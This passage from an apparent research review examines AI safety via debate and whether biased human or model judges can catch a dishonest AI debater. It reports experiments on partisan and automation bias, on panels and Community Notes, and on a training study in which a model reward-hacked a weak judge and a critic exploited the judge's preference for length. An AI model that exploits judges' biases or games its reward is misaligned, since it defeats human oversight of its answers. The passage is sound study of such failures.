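The same experiment also supports the critics. Reading a table of four numbers is the kind of small factual step that debate is supposed to produce, and partisans still did it less accurately when the right answer was unwelcome. Judges can still be biased on a small step if they can tell which party it helps. Because the direction of the bias is predictable, dishonest debaters could learn to end their arguments on such steps.

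Hiding the original question also creates a risk. Buhl and colleagues warn that a debater could define the same term differently in different parts of an argument. For example, "violence" might include property damage in one part but mean only killings in another. A judge who sees just one part would not notice the change. Developers may therefore have to choose between showing judges the context, which can trigger their loyalties, and hiding it, which can conceal a bad argument.

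In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of dividing up questions, though without debate. They collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items, many about dishonest or unsafe AI behaviour. In one condition, an AI system split each task into smaller ones, suggested answers where it was confident, and left the rest to the person. The most common answer among three people was right 64.5% of the time with this help and 62.5% without it. But on questions the AI model got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% with the help.

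On one set of questions, the AI system had already answered 96% of the smaller tasks, so people were mostly reviewing its work. This looks more like automation bias than group loyalty, and in a debate an opponent would challenge wrong suggestions. Shi and colleagues also caution that their comparison can't show that the help caused the change. Still, the result gives reason to doubt that smaller questions are enough for people to catch an AI system's mistakes.

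### Whether a good argument can outweigh a belief

Debate assumes that judges can be corrected, which depends on how much the quality of an argument matters to them compared with what they already believe. The psychologists Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann measured both in *For Everyday Arguments Prior Beliefs Play a Larger Role on Perceived Quality*. They asked people how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal, and had them rate the quality of an argument for each. Good arguments gave strong evidence, while bad ones had flaws such as circular reasoning or an appeal to tradition.

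Hedrih (2025) reports in *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* that people rated good arguments above bad ones, but favoured arguments they agreed with by a much wider margin. In the first experiment, belief affected ratings roughly three times as much as quality did. If that ratio held in a debate, a judge could easily prefer a bad argument for what they already believed to a good argument against it.

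For the third experiment, the researchers wrote arguments whose evidence contradicted itself. They arranged nearly the same sentences in different orders to reach a left-wing conclusion in one version and a right-wing conclusion in the other. Left- and right-leaning participants each gave higher ratings to the version that matched their politics. The evidence was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Yousefi, Deans-Browne and colleagues (2026), in *How Prior Attitudes Shape Argument Evaluation*, found a similar pattern among 840 British adults who rated arguments about immigration.

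These experiments are strong evidence of belief bias on political subjects, but they don't show that group loyalty causes it. People who lean left mostly hold left-wing beliefs, so either their loyalty or their beliefs could explain their ratings. The experiments also differ from debate because participants rated one argument at a time, with no opponent to point out that it was circular. And a low rating doesn't prove that an argument had no effect, since Trump's supporters learned from the FBI's figures even though they rated the article poorly.

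The results are more worrying for ordinary training from human feedback, in which people rate answers much as these participants rated arguments. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that developers rely on human judgments at every stage of this training, but researchers have paid little attention to how people make those judgments. The five bottlenecks they identify in human supervision include biased judgment, limited attention and lack of expertise.

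### Designing around biased judges

AISI's research agenda assumes that judges are flawed and looks for procedures that produce good AI systems anyway. One idea is to give more weight to confident verdicts, which should reduce random error because guesses would count for less. But this could increase group bias if partisans are most confident about claims that flatter their side. The agenda also proposes studying whether judges do better when they have more time, can question the AI system, or can discuss a case with others.

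Another approach is to keep judges away from questions they can't judge fairly. Irving and colleagues suggest it may be enough to know which questions these are. Buhl and colleagues suggest letting debaters block claims on which people are likely to be biased. Group bias should be easier to handle this way than many other errors, because researchers can look for it by showing the same debate to judges from both parties.

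If a question is blocked, the AI system gets no training from human verdicts on it. It would then have to apply what it had learned from other subjects to some of the political facts that people dispute most. Debaters might also block questions simply because they were losing. Irving and colleagues foresaw a similar problem with debaters that say a question is too hard to answer, and proposed rewarding such a debater only if it could persuade the judge that this was true. But a partisan judge may be too easily persuaded that nobody can know an unwelcome fact.

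## Experiments with judges who already hold a belief

Until 2024, most experiments on debate used questions in which judges had no stake, such as ones about a short story that only the debaters could read. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were right 84% of the time after debates between two people and 74% after hearing a single human consultant.

A judge who has never read the story has no opinion about it to give up, and none of the judge's friends would mind the answer. Later experiments used judges who already held a mistaken belief about the subject or already trusted the AI system a good deal. These experiments come closer to testing group loyalty, but none clearly used facts that threatened a judge's group.

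### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 people in the United States. Some held mainstream views on matters such as vaccines and masks, and others were sceptical. The participants judged claims about COVID-19 in 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions. OpenAI's GPT-4o served as both debaters and as the consultant. The last column below is the accuracy after debate minus the reported gap between the two methods.

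| Judges | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups. The study's best-known figure, 15.2 points, is the gap between debate and consultancy for mainstream judges. If those judges were also about 64% accurate before consultancy, then consultancy lowered their accuracy by about eight points, which would account for more than half of the gap.

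For sceptics, the gap between the methods was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. The data also don't show that debate's advantage was larger for mainstream judges than for sceptics. Oddly, mainstream judges did worse than sceptics with a consultant. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are warier of any single adviser, but this difference could also be due to chance.

These judges held real opinions on a subject that had divided Americans, so the study is more relevant to group loyalty than questions about a short story are. But the two groups were almost equally accurate at the start. If sceptics had been rejecting true claims out of loyalty to other sceptics, we might expect them to have been much less accurate. Many of the claims may not have mattered to either side. Someone who thinks masks are useless can still accept that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than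 surgical ones.

Alternatively, some true claims may have been awkward for sceptics and others for the mainstream, so that each group's mistakes balanced out. Average accuracy can't rule this out. Rahman and colleagues also recorded whether judges were conservative, liberal or moderate, and used this to help predict overall accuracy. To detect group bias, they would have needed a separate score for each judge on the claims their own group would rather deny.

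The published version of the study also covers climate change, Kahan's main example of a group symbol. It reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects. The gaps for COVID-19 average about 10 points, so the gap for climate is probably 4. We would expect a smaller advantage on climate if loyalty made judges harder to correct. But the climate claims may have been harder or easier for other reasons, and the comparison is again with consultancy, so it doesn't show how much judges learned from debate.

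The debaters in these sessions also posed little risk of manipulating the judge, since they didn't know what the judge believed and hadn't been trained on judges' verdicts. In classifications by two AI models, debaters presented conflicting evidence on about two-thirds of claims and rarely tried to build rapport or appeal to emotion. A system trained to win might learn to appeal to the judge's loyalties, so debate could work less well when developers actually use it than it did in these sessions.

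### Mistakes that no group shares

People also hold false beliefs that have nothing to do with any group. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested such beliefs about ten scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, including nuclear fusion and images of black holes.

Each judge first chose between two general statements, for example that people have built aircraft that fly faster than sound, or that nobody has built a reliable one. The judge then chose between two specific statements. The true one was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The other was that it funded research into such flights and gave up because they weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never existed will probably choose the story about research. The judge then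 read three rounds of debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and chose between the specific statements again.

Among the 92 judges who read a debate, the share who chose the true statement rose from 41.3% beforehand to 57.6% afterwards. Nineteen people switched to the truth and four switched away from it. Another 80 judges each questioned a single consultant, which argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. Sixteen switched to the truth and 18 switched away from it, so their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, a bigger increase than debate produced.

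The judges who read debates started out worse than chance, and unusually bad scores tend to improve when people answer again, but this probably explains only a small part of the gain. If judges who started wrong had been just as likely to switch as those who started right, about 14 of the 23 who switched would have moved to the truth and nine away from it. In fact, 19 moved to the truth and four moved away. A comparison with people who answered twice without reading anything would have been a firmer test, but the experiment didn't include such a group.

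Judges who had chosen the wrong general statement seemed to benefit most. Their accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44.4%, compared with a rise from 61.7% to 70.2% among judges who had chosen the right one. Each group had only about 45 people, so neither change is statistically reliable on its own.

After the debate, 25 of the 45 judges with the wrong general belief still chose the false statement. These judges had learned a lot and had no group to protect, yet a developer who used only their verdicts would reward the lying debater more often than the honest one. A false belief that most judges share can therefore be a problem for debate even without group loyalty.

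Carro and colleagues also tested whether debate changed the underlying belief or only the answer to one question. They had 89 judges read a debate on one question and then answer another on the same topic. After a debate about American policy on supersonic flights, for example, a judge might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The judges answered the second question correctly 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the original question before the debate. The researchers take this as a sign that the benefit carried over, but the result could be due to chance.

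More confident judges were right more often. Across several of the team's experiments, 61.3% of judges who had read a debate were right. Of the 27.6% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. Developers who kept only confident verdicts would get more accurate data but much less of it, at least from judges with no side to favour.

None of these mistakes would affect anyone's standing with friends, because political parties don't disagree about questions such as whether Concorde existed. Carro and colleagues avoided politically polarised subjects partly because, they argue, such subjects often lack an objective answer. Many political questions do lack one, but experimenters have found plenty that have one, such as whether violent crime has fallen since the early 1990s or whether Iraq had stockpiles of banned weapons in 2003. Researchers could put questions like these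 to the judges of a debate.

### When the judge trusts the machine

A judge can also have a prior belief about the AI system. Automation bias is a bigger risk with a system that is usually right than with a consultant that is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues studied this by telling judges that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". Its answers were right 75% of the time.

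In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four questions that are hard for non-specialists, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. They guessed, questioned a chatbot for as long as they liked, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have reached 75% by copying the answers the model gave when the researchers asked it directly.

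The model had answered one of each person's four questions wrongly. People got the right answer in 72 of these 192 cases (37.5%). In 20 of the 72, the chatbot had supported the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, about a fifth of the 192, people got the chatbot to contradict itself or worked out the right answer from what it told them. The other 12 were mostly slips or luck. Recchia and colleagues point out that looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently lying or mistaken.

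Half the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers, which is similar to a debate with one round. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer than the others did, and they were more accurate on the questions it had got wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, but this difference wasn't statistically clear. Reading both sides seems to have reduced automation bias when the model was wrong, which is when that bias does the most harm. The finding about the model's errors was exploratory, though, and needs to be replicated.

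For the second experiment, the researchers hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. They read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes searching the internet to check it. Half also received a list of things to look up, written by GPT-4. The list didn't help. People with it were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without it.

Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, including when it was wrong. This happened even in a group that earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias. An answer with a wrong conclusion usually contains some true statements, and people who found support for one of them may have become more confident in the conclusion too.

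Ten other people did the same research without seeing any AI answer, and they too averaged 73%. But two scored about 90% and 88%, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two others scored below 60%. The scores of people who had seen GPT-4's answers were clustered much more closely around 74%, near the model's own 75%. Ten people are too few to prove much, but we would expect this pattern if most people who saw the answers usually followed them.

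Someone who only wants the right answer can sensibly go along with the model. But a judge who always agrees is useless for oversight, because they find none of the model's mistakes, and training on their verdicts rewards those mistakes as well as the correct answers.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, those who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. The likely explanation is that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise deferred to the model. This strategy works only as long as people know things the model doesn't.

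It is also harder for debate to improve on a model's answers when the model is usually right. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues wrote that they knew of no public test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who were simply given a modern frontier model's preferred answer. The experiments on COVID-19 and on little-known technologies don't provide such a test, because they compared debate with a consultant that had to argue for an assigned answer.

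Recchia and colleagues' questions weren't about party politics, so we don't know how trust in a machine combines with loyalty to a group. When an AI system correctly reports something unwelcome, trust should make judges more likely to accept it and loyalty should make them less likely to. But when the system is wrong in a way that flatters the judge's party, both make the judge more likely to accept the error. Partisan judges may therefore be worst at catching an AI system's flattering mistakes, which could matter more for training than their resistance to unwelcome truths.

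### Influence without a prior belief

Judges with no opinion about the subject or the system can still be influenced by things other than evidence. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 369 participants judged AI-written debates about detective stories. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. Each participant read one debate, without having read the story, and decided who was guilty. A correct answer earned a small bonus.

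In most of the debates, the researchers changed how either the honest or the dishonest side presented its case, but left the facts of the story alone. On average, these changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the altered side (95% confidence interval: 2.9 to 14.2 points). If an honest debater would normally win 55% of debates, an 8.6-point gain for its opponent would reduce that to about 46%, and training would start to favour the dishonest debater.

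The researchers tried each altered debate on six AI models and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore don't show what a typical change in presentation would do. But training also selects for techniques that win, so the screened debates may be a fair guide to what trained debaters would eventually use. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether AI systems learn such techniques by themselves.

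Noticing the change might make a judge less likely to choose the altered side. The 88 participants who correctly identified that side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. However, participants gave their verdict before they were asked which side had been altered, so some may have just named the side they had already rejected.

Judges were also right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. By Kovařík and Carey's test, a large effect of speaking order is a sign that a debate may be far from the truth. But the experiment used only four stories, and the speaking order was the same in every version of a story. The honest side spoke first in two of the stories, which may have been easier to solve than the other two.

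The participants had no group to defend and had never heard of the suspects, but the effect of presentation was about as large as the 9-point partisan bias that Stagnaro and colleagues found when people read tables of political data. A debater that could use both presentation and partisan bias might gain more than from either alone, but nobody has tested this.

### The four studies compared

| Study | Judge's prior belief | Was a group at stake? | Main effect | Main weakness |
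|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 | Perhaps, but both camps started about equally accurate | Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both camps | Unclear whether the claims threatened anyone's identity |
| Carro and colleagues | Right or wrong beliefs about little-known technologies | No | Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%; consultancy did not help | Only 92 judges read the main debates, and no group answered twice without arguments |
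| Recchia and colleagues | Belief that the model is usually right | No | Judges scored 71% to 74%, no better than the model's 75% | Tested simple forms of help, not a full debate |
| Liu and colleagues | None | No | Presentation moved verdicts by 8.6 points | Four stories, with altered debates selected for their effect |

The results on COVID-19 and on technology are good evidence that debate can correct some judges who start with a false belief, but they provide little evidence about judges who would suffer socially for changing their minds.

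### The missing experiment

An experiment on group loyalty would need real partisans as judges, facts that are verifiable and awkward for one side, and a control group that sees no arguments. None of the four studies combines all three.

The researchers would recruit Democrats and Republicans by how attached they are to their party, not by what they think about the topic. Some true answers should be awkward for Democrats, some for Republicans and some for neither. To avoid relying on their own sense of what is awkward, the researchers could ask other members of each party whether their friends would think less of someone who gave that answer, much as Kahan's team pretested its invented professors. Judges from both parties would then read the same debates. If each party's judges did worse than the other party's when the true answer was awkward for their own side, the difficulty of the questions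 couldn't explain the pattern.

Every judge would first give a verdict and a confidence rating. Researchers would then randomly assign each judge to read a debate, a single answer from a system that is usually right, or nothing before answering again. All three groups would earn money for accuracy. The group that read nothing would be the control, and comparing the other two groups would show whether debate is better than trusting a good model.

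The researchers would have to report results for welcome and unwelcome facts separately. Suppose that without arguments, judges assess 60% of welcome facts and 45% of unwelcome ones correctly. If debate raises these figures to 75% and 60%, it has helped equally with both, and the 15-point gap was there before. If it raises them to 75% and 47%, it has barely helped with unwelcome facts. Yet average accuracy over equal numbers of each would still rise by 8.5 points, more than Rahman and colleagues found, and debate would look successful.

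Even a clear difference of this kind could come from prior beliefs, and adjusting for judges' first answers would only partly correct for them. Experimenters could avoid this problem by varying the threat at random, telling half the judges that members of their own party will see their verdicts and promising the other half that nobody will. Who sees a verdict doesn't affect whether the claim is true, so a judge who cares only about the evidence should ignore it. If judges who expected to be seen were less accurate on unwelcome facts but not on welcome ones, the most likely cause would be loyalty to their party.

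If the experiment doesn't find this effect, loyalty could still be biasing the judges, because people may protect their group out of habit even when nobody is watching. Promising privacy to randomly chosen judges would detect only the part of the bias that depends on an audience. Measuring that part is still useful, because developers could remove it by keeping verdicts private.

The experiment should also include debaters that are told the judge's party. Neither Rahman and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues told debaters what their human judges believed, which may have made the judges' task easier than it would be with trained debaters.

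All this would take many verdicts. Suppose judges who read no arguments are right about 80% of welcome facts and 71% of unwelcome ones, a gap of 9 points, and that debate cuts the gap in half by raising the lower figure to 75.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual level of statistical significance, the researchers would need roughly this many verdicts in each of the four combinations of method and type of fact:

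*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²

Here *d* is the change in the gap, 0.045. *V* measures how much individual verdicts vary. It is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the four combinations, where *p* is the share of correct verdicts in each, and comes to about 0.71. The experiment would therefore need about 2,750 verdicts per combination, or 11,000 in all. The true number would be higher, because one person's verdicts tend to be similar and because neutral questions, the single-answer group and the test of publicity would each need their own verdicts.

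That is far more than the 448 debate sessions in the study of COVID-19 or the 92 judges in the main debate experiment on technology, but it is feasible. Recchia and colleagues collected about 5,000 verdicts from 106 freelancers, each based on about 20 minutes of research.

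## Whether panels or AI judges can offset group bias

If group loyalty biases individual judges, a panel drawn from rival groups might cancel some of that bias. Suppose the true answer in a debate is awkward for group B, and members of group A choose it 75% of the time but members of group B only 35%. Three judges read the debate separately, and the majority decides.

A panel of three A judges is right if at least two of them choose the true answer. The chance that all three do is 0.75³, or about 0.42. The chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, also about 0.42, because any one of the three could be the judge who is wrong. The panel is therefore right about 0.84 of the time. A panel of two A judges and one B judge is right if both A judges are right, or if only one A judge is right and the B judge is too.

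| Panel | Calculation | Chance of a right verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Three A | 0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 | 84% |
| Two A, one B | 0.75² + (2 × 0.75 × 0.25) × 0.35 | 69% |
| One A, two B | 0.35² + (2 × 0.35 × 0.65) × 0.75 | 46% |
| Three B | 0.35³ + 3 × 0.35² × 0.65 | 28% |

A majority vote of three B judges is right less often than a single B judge, and a majority vote of nine would be right only 17% of the time. In a small panel, a majority sometimes chooses the true answer by luck. In a larger panel, the share of B judges who choose it will usually be closer to 35%, so they form a majority less often. The same process makes larger panels of A judges more accurate, and nine of them would be right 95% of the time. The French mathematician Condorcet described both effects in 1785.

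A large panel drawn equally from both groups will usually be right only if its members' average accuracy is above 50%. If A judges are right 75% of the time and B judges 35%, the average is 55%, so a panel of 30 would be right about 73% of the time and a panel of 300 about 97%. If A judges were right only 60% of the time, the average would fall to 47.5%, and a large panel would usually be wrong.

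Small mixed panels gain less. Suppose half of the disputed facts are awkward for B and the other half are awkward for A, with the percentages reversed. Three A judges would average 56%, and a mixed panel of three would average 58%. Mixing affects the direction of the mistakes more than their number. If the majority alternates between the groups, the wrong verdicts no longer favour one side. This matters because systematic errors are the ones that training can exploit.

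All these figures assume that judges make their mistakes independently. Judges who read the same misleading argument may all fall for it, in which case a panel of nine may be little better than one person.

### Groups that talk and groups that vote

Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, found that people's beliefs became more accurate when they exchanged information only with members of their own party, though one might expect this to make them more biased. The gap between the parties also shrank, according to George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*.

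This is consistent with the calculation for three B judges, because a judge whose belief moves partway towards the truth may still vote for the false answer. Becker also pointed out that the participants were motivated to be accurate, and that a group trying to stir up controversy might behave differently. That makes the result more relevant to paid judges than to people arguing on X.

Konstantinos Voudouris and others suggested that juries might be harder for AI systems to exploit than single judges. Carro and colleagues followed this up with their debates about little-known technologies, combining verdicts that people had given separately into panel votes. By simple majority, the panels were right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after it. When more confident judges' votes counted for more, the panels were right 45.8% of the time before and 65.3% after.

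Most of this improvement came from the debate. The percentages fit a total of 72 panels. If that is correct, the debate raised the number of correct panels by a net 14, with or without weighting votes by confidence. The weighting added two correct panels both before and after the debate. Individual judges in these experiments were right about 61% of the time after a debate, so voting added only a few percentage points. Even three fully independent judges with that accuracy would reach the right majority verdict only 67% of the time.

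If votes on a political question were weighted by confidence, one partisan who is 95% confident in a falsehood that flatters their group would outweigh two people who vote correctly with 45% confidence each.

Other participants discussed the debate in groups of two to four, with a neutral coordinator, for three to ten minutes. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after. In another version, one person deliberated with two AI models that argued for opposite answers. Accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

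These panels mixed people with right and wrong prior beliefs, but not people from rival groups. The experiment therefore supports the claim that voting helps modestly when some judges are mistaken, but it doesn't show whether voting would help when judges are loyal to a group.

### Which juries people accept

When a panel decides what the public sees, people on the losing side also need to accept its authority. Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, asked 3,000 Americans to rate hypothetical juries that would decide whether online posts were harmfully misleading. Participants imagined disagreeing with the jury's decision, then answered five questions about matters such as its fairness and trustworthiness.

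| Who decides | Average legitimacy, 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Nationally representative jury of 30, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.21 |
| Three experts on the subject, without discussion | 4.17 |
| Politically balanced jury of 30, with a knowledge test and discussion | 4.15 |
| Politically balanced jury of three, without a test or discussion | 3.61 |
| Three social media users, without a test or discussion | 3.15 |
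| Computer algorithm | 2.97 |
| Coin flip | 2.78 |

Increasing a jury from three people to 30 made it more legitimate, but increasing it to 3,000 made it no more legitimate than 30 did. Accuracy followed a similar pattern in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, where crowds of ordinary people had mostly stopped improving by 26 members.

Republicans rated the best juries of ordinary people above the best expert panels, and Democrats did the reverse. Both parties considered a jury more legitimate if its members had passed a knowledge test. Martel and colleagues infer that Republicans object less to expertise than to the particular people who have it.

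People also preferred juries that discussed the case, although discussion did not improve accuracy in Carro and colleagues' experiment. Since it did little harm there, a developer might still include discussion to make the verdict more acceptable. But these ratings are of juries described in the abstract. Someone who approves of a balanced jury in a survey may feel differently when it rules against a post they have shared.

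### Requiring rivals to agree

X's Community Notes system gives rival groups more say than a majority vote does. Contributors tend to rate notes by members of the other party as unhelpful, according to research cited by Mohammadi and Yasseri (2025), in *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments*. X therefore shows a note only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. In simplified form, its algorithm explains each rating like this:

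rating = average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's slant)

The algorithm estimates the last four quantities from past ratings, so nobody has to state their politics. Suppose 90 left-leaning raters rate a note 1 and 10 right-leaning raters rate it 0. Its plain average is 0.9, but slant explains the whole pattern. If the average rating on the site is 0.5, the note's helpfulness is zero. A note that both sides rate 0.8 has no slant and a helpfulness of 0.3, so it ranks higher despite its lower plain average.

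This rule leaves many questions undecided. If one A judge and one B judge from the opening example had to agree, they would reach a verdict only 43% of the time, and 62% of those verdicts would be right. Mohammadi and Yasseri report that in the first four years of X's programme, only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note displayed one, and the notes took 26 hours on average to appear. *Needs More Ratings* (2026) cites research in which the share was 9%, and reports that about 80% of a post's engagement typically happens before a note appears. The notes themselves seem to be good, though. Medical professionals judged 98% of a set of notes about COVID-19 vaccines to be accurate.

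In AI training, the missing verdicts would matter more than a day's delay, which would have little effect. Most of them would concern the facts that divide the groups, so the AI system would learn least about those facts.

AI systems now write many of the notes. For *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) ran their own AI writer on X from November 2025 to January 2026. It searched the web, was told to look for sources across the political spectrum, and posted 1,614 notes, which X labelled as AI-written. Li and Bakker compared these with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings by X's ordinary volunteers.

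Politically neutral and left-leaning raters both scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than the human ones on a scale from 0 to 1, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. Li and Bakker's main statistical model, which treats politics as a continuous scale, implies that raters far enough to the right preferred the human notes.

AI notes reached "helpful" status less often than human notes (13.1% against 18.0%). Li and Bakker attribute this largely to timing. The AI writer could respond only after enough users had flagged a post, so its notes tended to arrive later and collect fewer ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When they recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher than the human notes (0.21 against 0.18).

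Raters more often credited the AI notes with good sources and less often called them biased. They were also more likely to say the AI notes weren't needed, frequently because the AI writer had corrected a joke or an opinion. The experiment shows that a mixed audience can accept AI corrections, but not that those corrections are more accurate, since a note can be rated "helpful" without being true.

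AI writers have raised the number of helpful notes shown on X by 86%, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026), mostly by covering posts where no human had proposed a note. Indicator reported in May 2026 that eight bots were writing half of the notes, and objected that a few hobbyists and researchers now held power meant for the community. Volunteers with different political views still decide which notes appear, which limits that power. But they can approve only notes that someone has written, so the bots' operators strongly influence which claims get corrected.

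AI can also help people write notes that the other side will accept. Mohammadi and Yasseri had 893 people write a note and then revise it after feedback from GPT-4. People were less likely to engage with feedback that argued against their note, but those who did were the most likely to improve it.

### Replacing the judges with models

Running a model judge thousands of times costs less than assembling a panel once. Rahman and colleagues tested model judges by giving GPT-4o the age, politics, beliefs about COVID-19 and other characteristics of each of their human judges. After debates, these persona judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time.

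The persona judges were more accurate than the people they imitated, but did not imitate them closely. They agreed with the human verdicts after 66% of debates, while two unrelated judges with the same accuracy rates would agree about 61% of the time just because both are often right. GPT-4o seems to have adopted each person's profile without making most of that person's mistakes, so its success doesn't show that debate can overcome a real sceptic's bias. It is unclear why a persona should make the model more accurate. GPT-4o also wrote the debates, so the arguments may have been unusually easy for it to follow.

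Carro and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Models that received no instructions about what to believe often knew the answer already, and debate had mixed effects on their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also fell, from 85.3% to 78.9%, but that drop could be chance. Carro and colleagues also told models to hold a general belief about the topic, either true or false. Under those instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 50.3% to 60.1% after debates, but Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

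Panels of models had the problem that the opening calculation predicts. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and most of them held the false belief, voting preserved the mistake, and increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not reliably help. Discussion among seven copies reduced accuracy from 50.9% to 48.1%, although that could be chance. When the seven judges came from several different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

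Minority judges account for much of this difference. In panels of seven copies of one model, they changed their answers 16.5% of the time when their belief was true and 8.6% when it was false. In the diverse panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Variety therefore seems to help, but the diverse judges also had different demographic personas, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety mattered.

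Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such mixed results in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. In their debates, one model proposes a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is correct. They compared debate with a consultant that defends its own answer, which is a fairer comparison than a consultant that must defend an assigned answer.

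The critic helped in three of five model pairings, raising the judge's score by 7 to 16 points on a measure that weights right and wrong solutions equally. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection instead of checking it.

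Such checking is harder for political facts. A critic of a computer program can supply an input that makes it fail, and the judge can work through that input. But a critic who disputes a crime statistic usually has to cite another source, and the judge must decide which source to rely on. If a model acting as judge rates the accurate source as unreliable, a better critic may not help.

### Training against a model judge

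The models in those experiments had not been trained to win debates. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when training rewards a model for convincing a weaker model judge. This can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a higher reward without doing the task better. The researchers used mathematics problems with known answers, but withheld the answers from training and used them to check whether the judge was being fooled.

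Without an opponent, the model's reward kept rising while its answers became less accurate. In the debate version, the same model also learned to act as a critic. The judge voted eight times on each solution. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. With debate, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without a critic and 74.7% with one. A model trained on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

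This is good evidence that debate can protect a weak judge during training, which the experiments with human judges couldn't test. But the protection depended on finding and blocking one of the judge's biases. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Asking the judge eight times could not fix this, since all eight votes came from the same model and shared its bias. Kenton and colleagues solved it by limiting critics to 150 words.

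A political leaning in the judge could be exploited in the same way, and a word limit would not remove it. The researchers could see the judge's accuracy falling in mathematics because they had the answers. They would have to agree on a disputed political fact before they could measure the judge's accuracy on it.

### Whose view the model judge holds

The main objection to replacing people with models is that a model's answers on disputed facts depend on the text and human ratings its developer chose, and on the instructions it receives. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right answer 85.3% of the time before the debate when it had no assigned belief. When instructed to hold the false belief, it was right 13.1% of the time, and debate reduced this to 8.1%. Those instructions asked the model to play a part, so its answers may reflect role-play more than belief, but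 whoever writes a judge's instructions can still largely determine its verdicts.

Different judges would also reach different verdicts on the same posts. Glauser cites a finding that, of the posts Community Notes had deemed misleading, Grok and Perplexity rated between 21% and 28% as true. This doesn't show which was right, but it means replacing the mixed human panel with either chatbot would change many decisions.

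The public may also reject an AI judge's verdict. Participants in Martel and colleagues' study rated a computer algorithm only slightly above a coin flip, and its ratings were similar across parties. A Republican who distrusts fact-checkers might therefore distrust an AI judge even more.

Defenders of model judges can reply that human judges also have views on disputed facts, and that a model's views are easier to test. A developer can show a model two versions of the same debate, changing only which party the fact embarrasses, and repeat this with thousands of debates, whereas a person would remember the first version. If the verdict changes with the party, the developer has found a bias to correct. But the test won't reveal that a model has learned a false statistic, because the model will give the same wrong verdict in both versions. Judges from several developers might catch some of these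 errors, but models trained on much of the same text may share them.

The survey evidence about acceptance may also be out of date. Martel and colleagues ran their survey in summer 2023, and respondents may have taken "a computer algorithm" to mean a spam filter rather than a system that hears arguments and explains its decision. They note that people who discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 trusted AI more afterwards.

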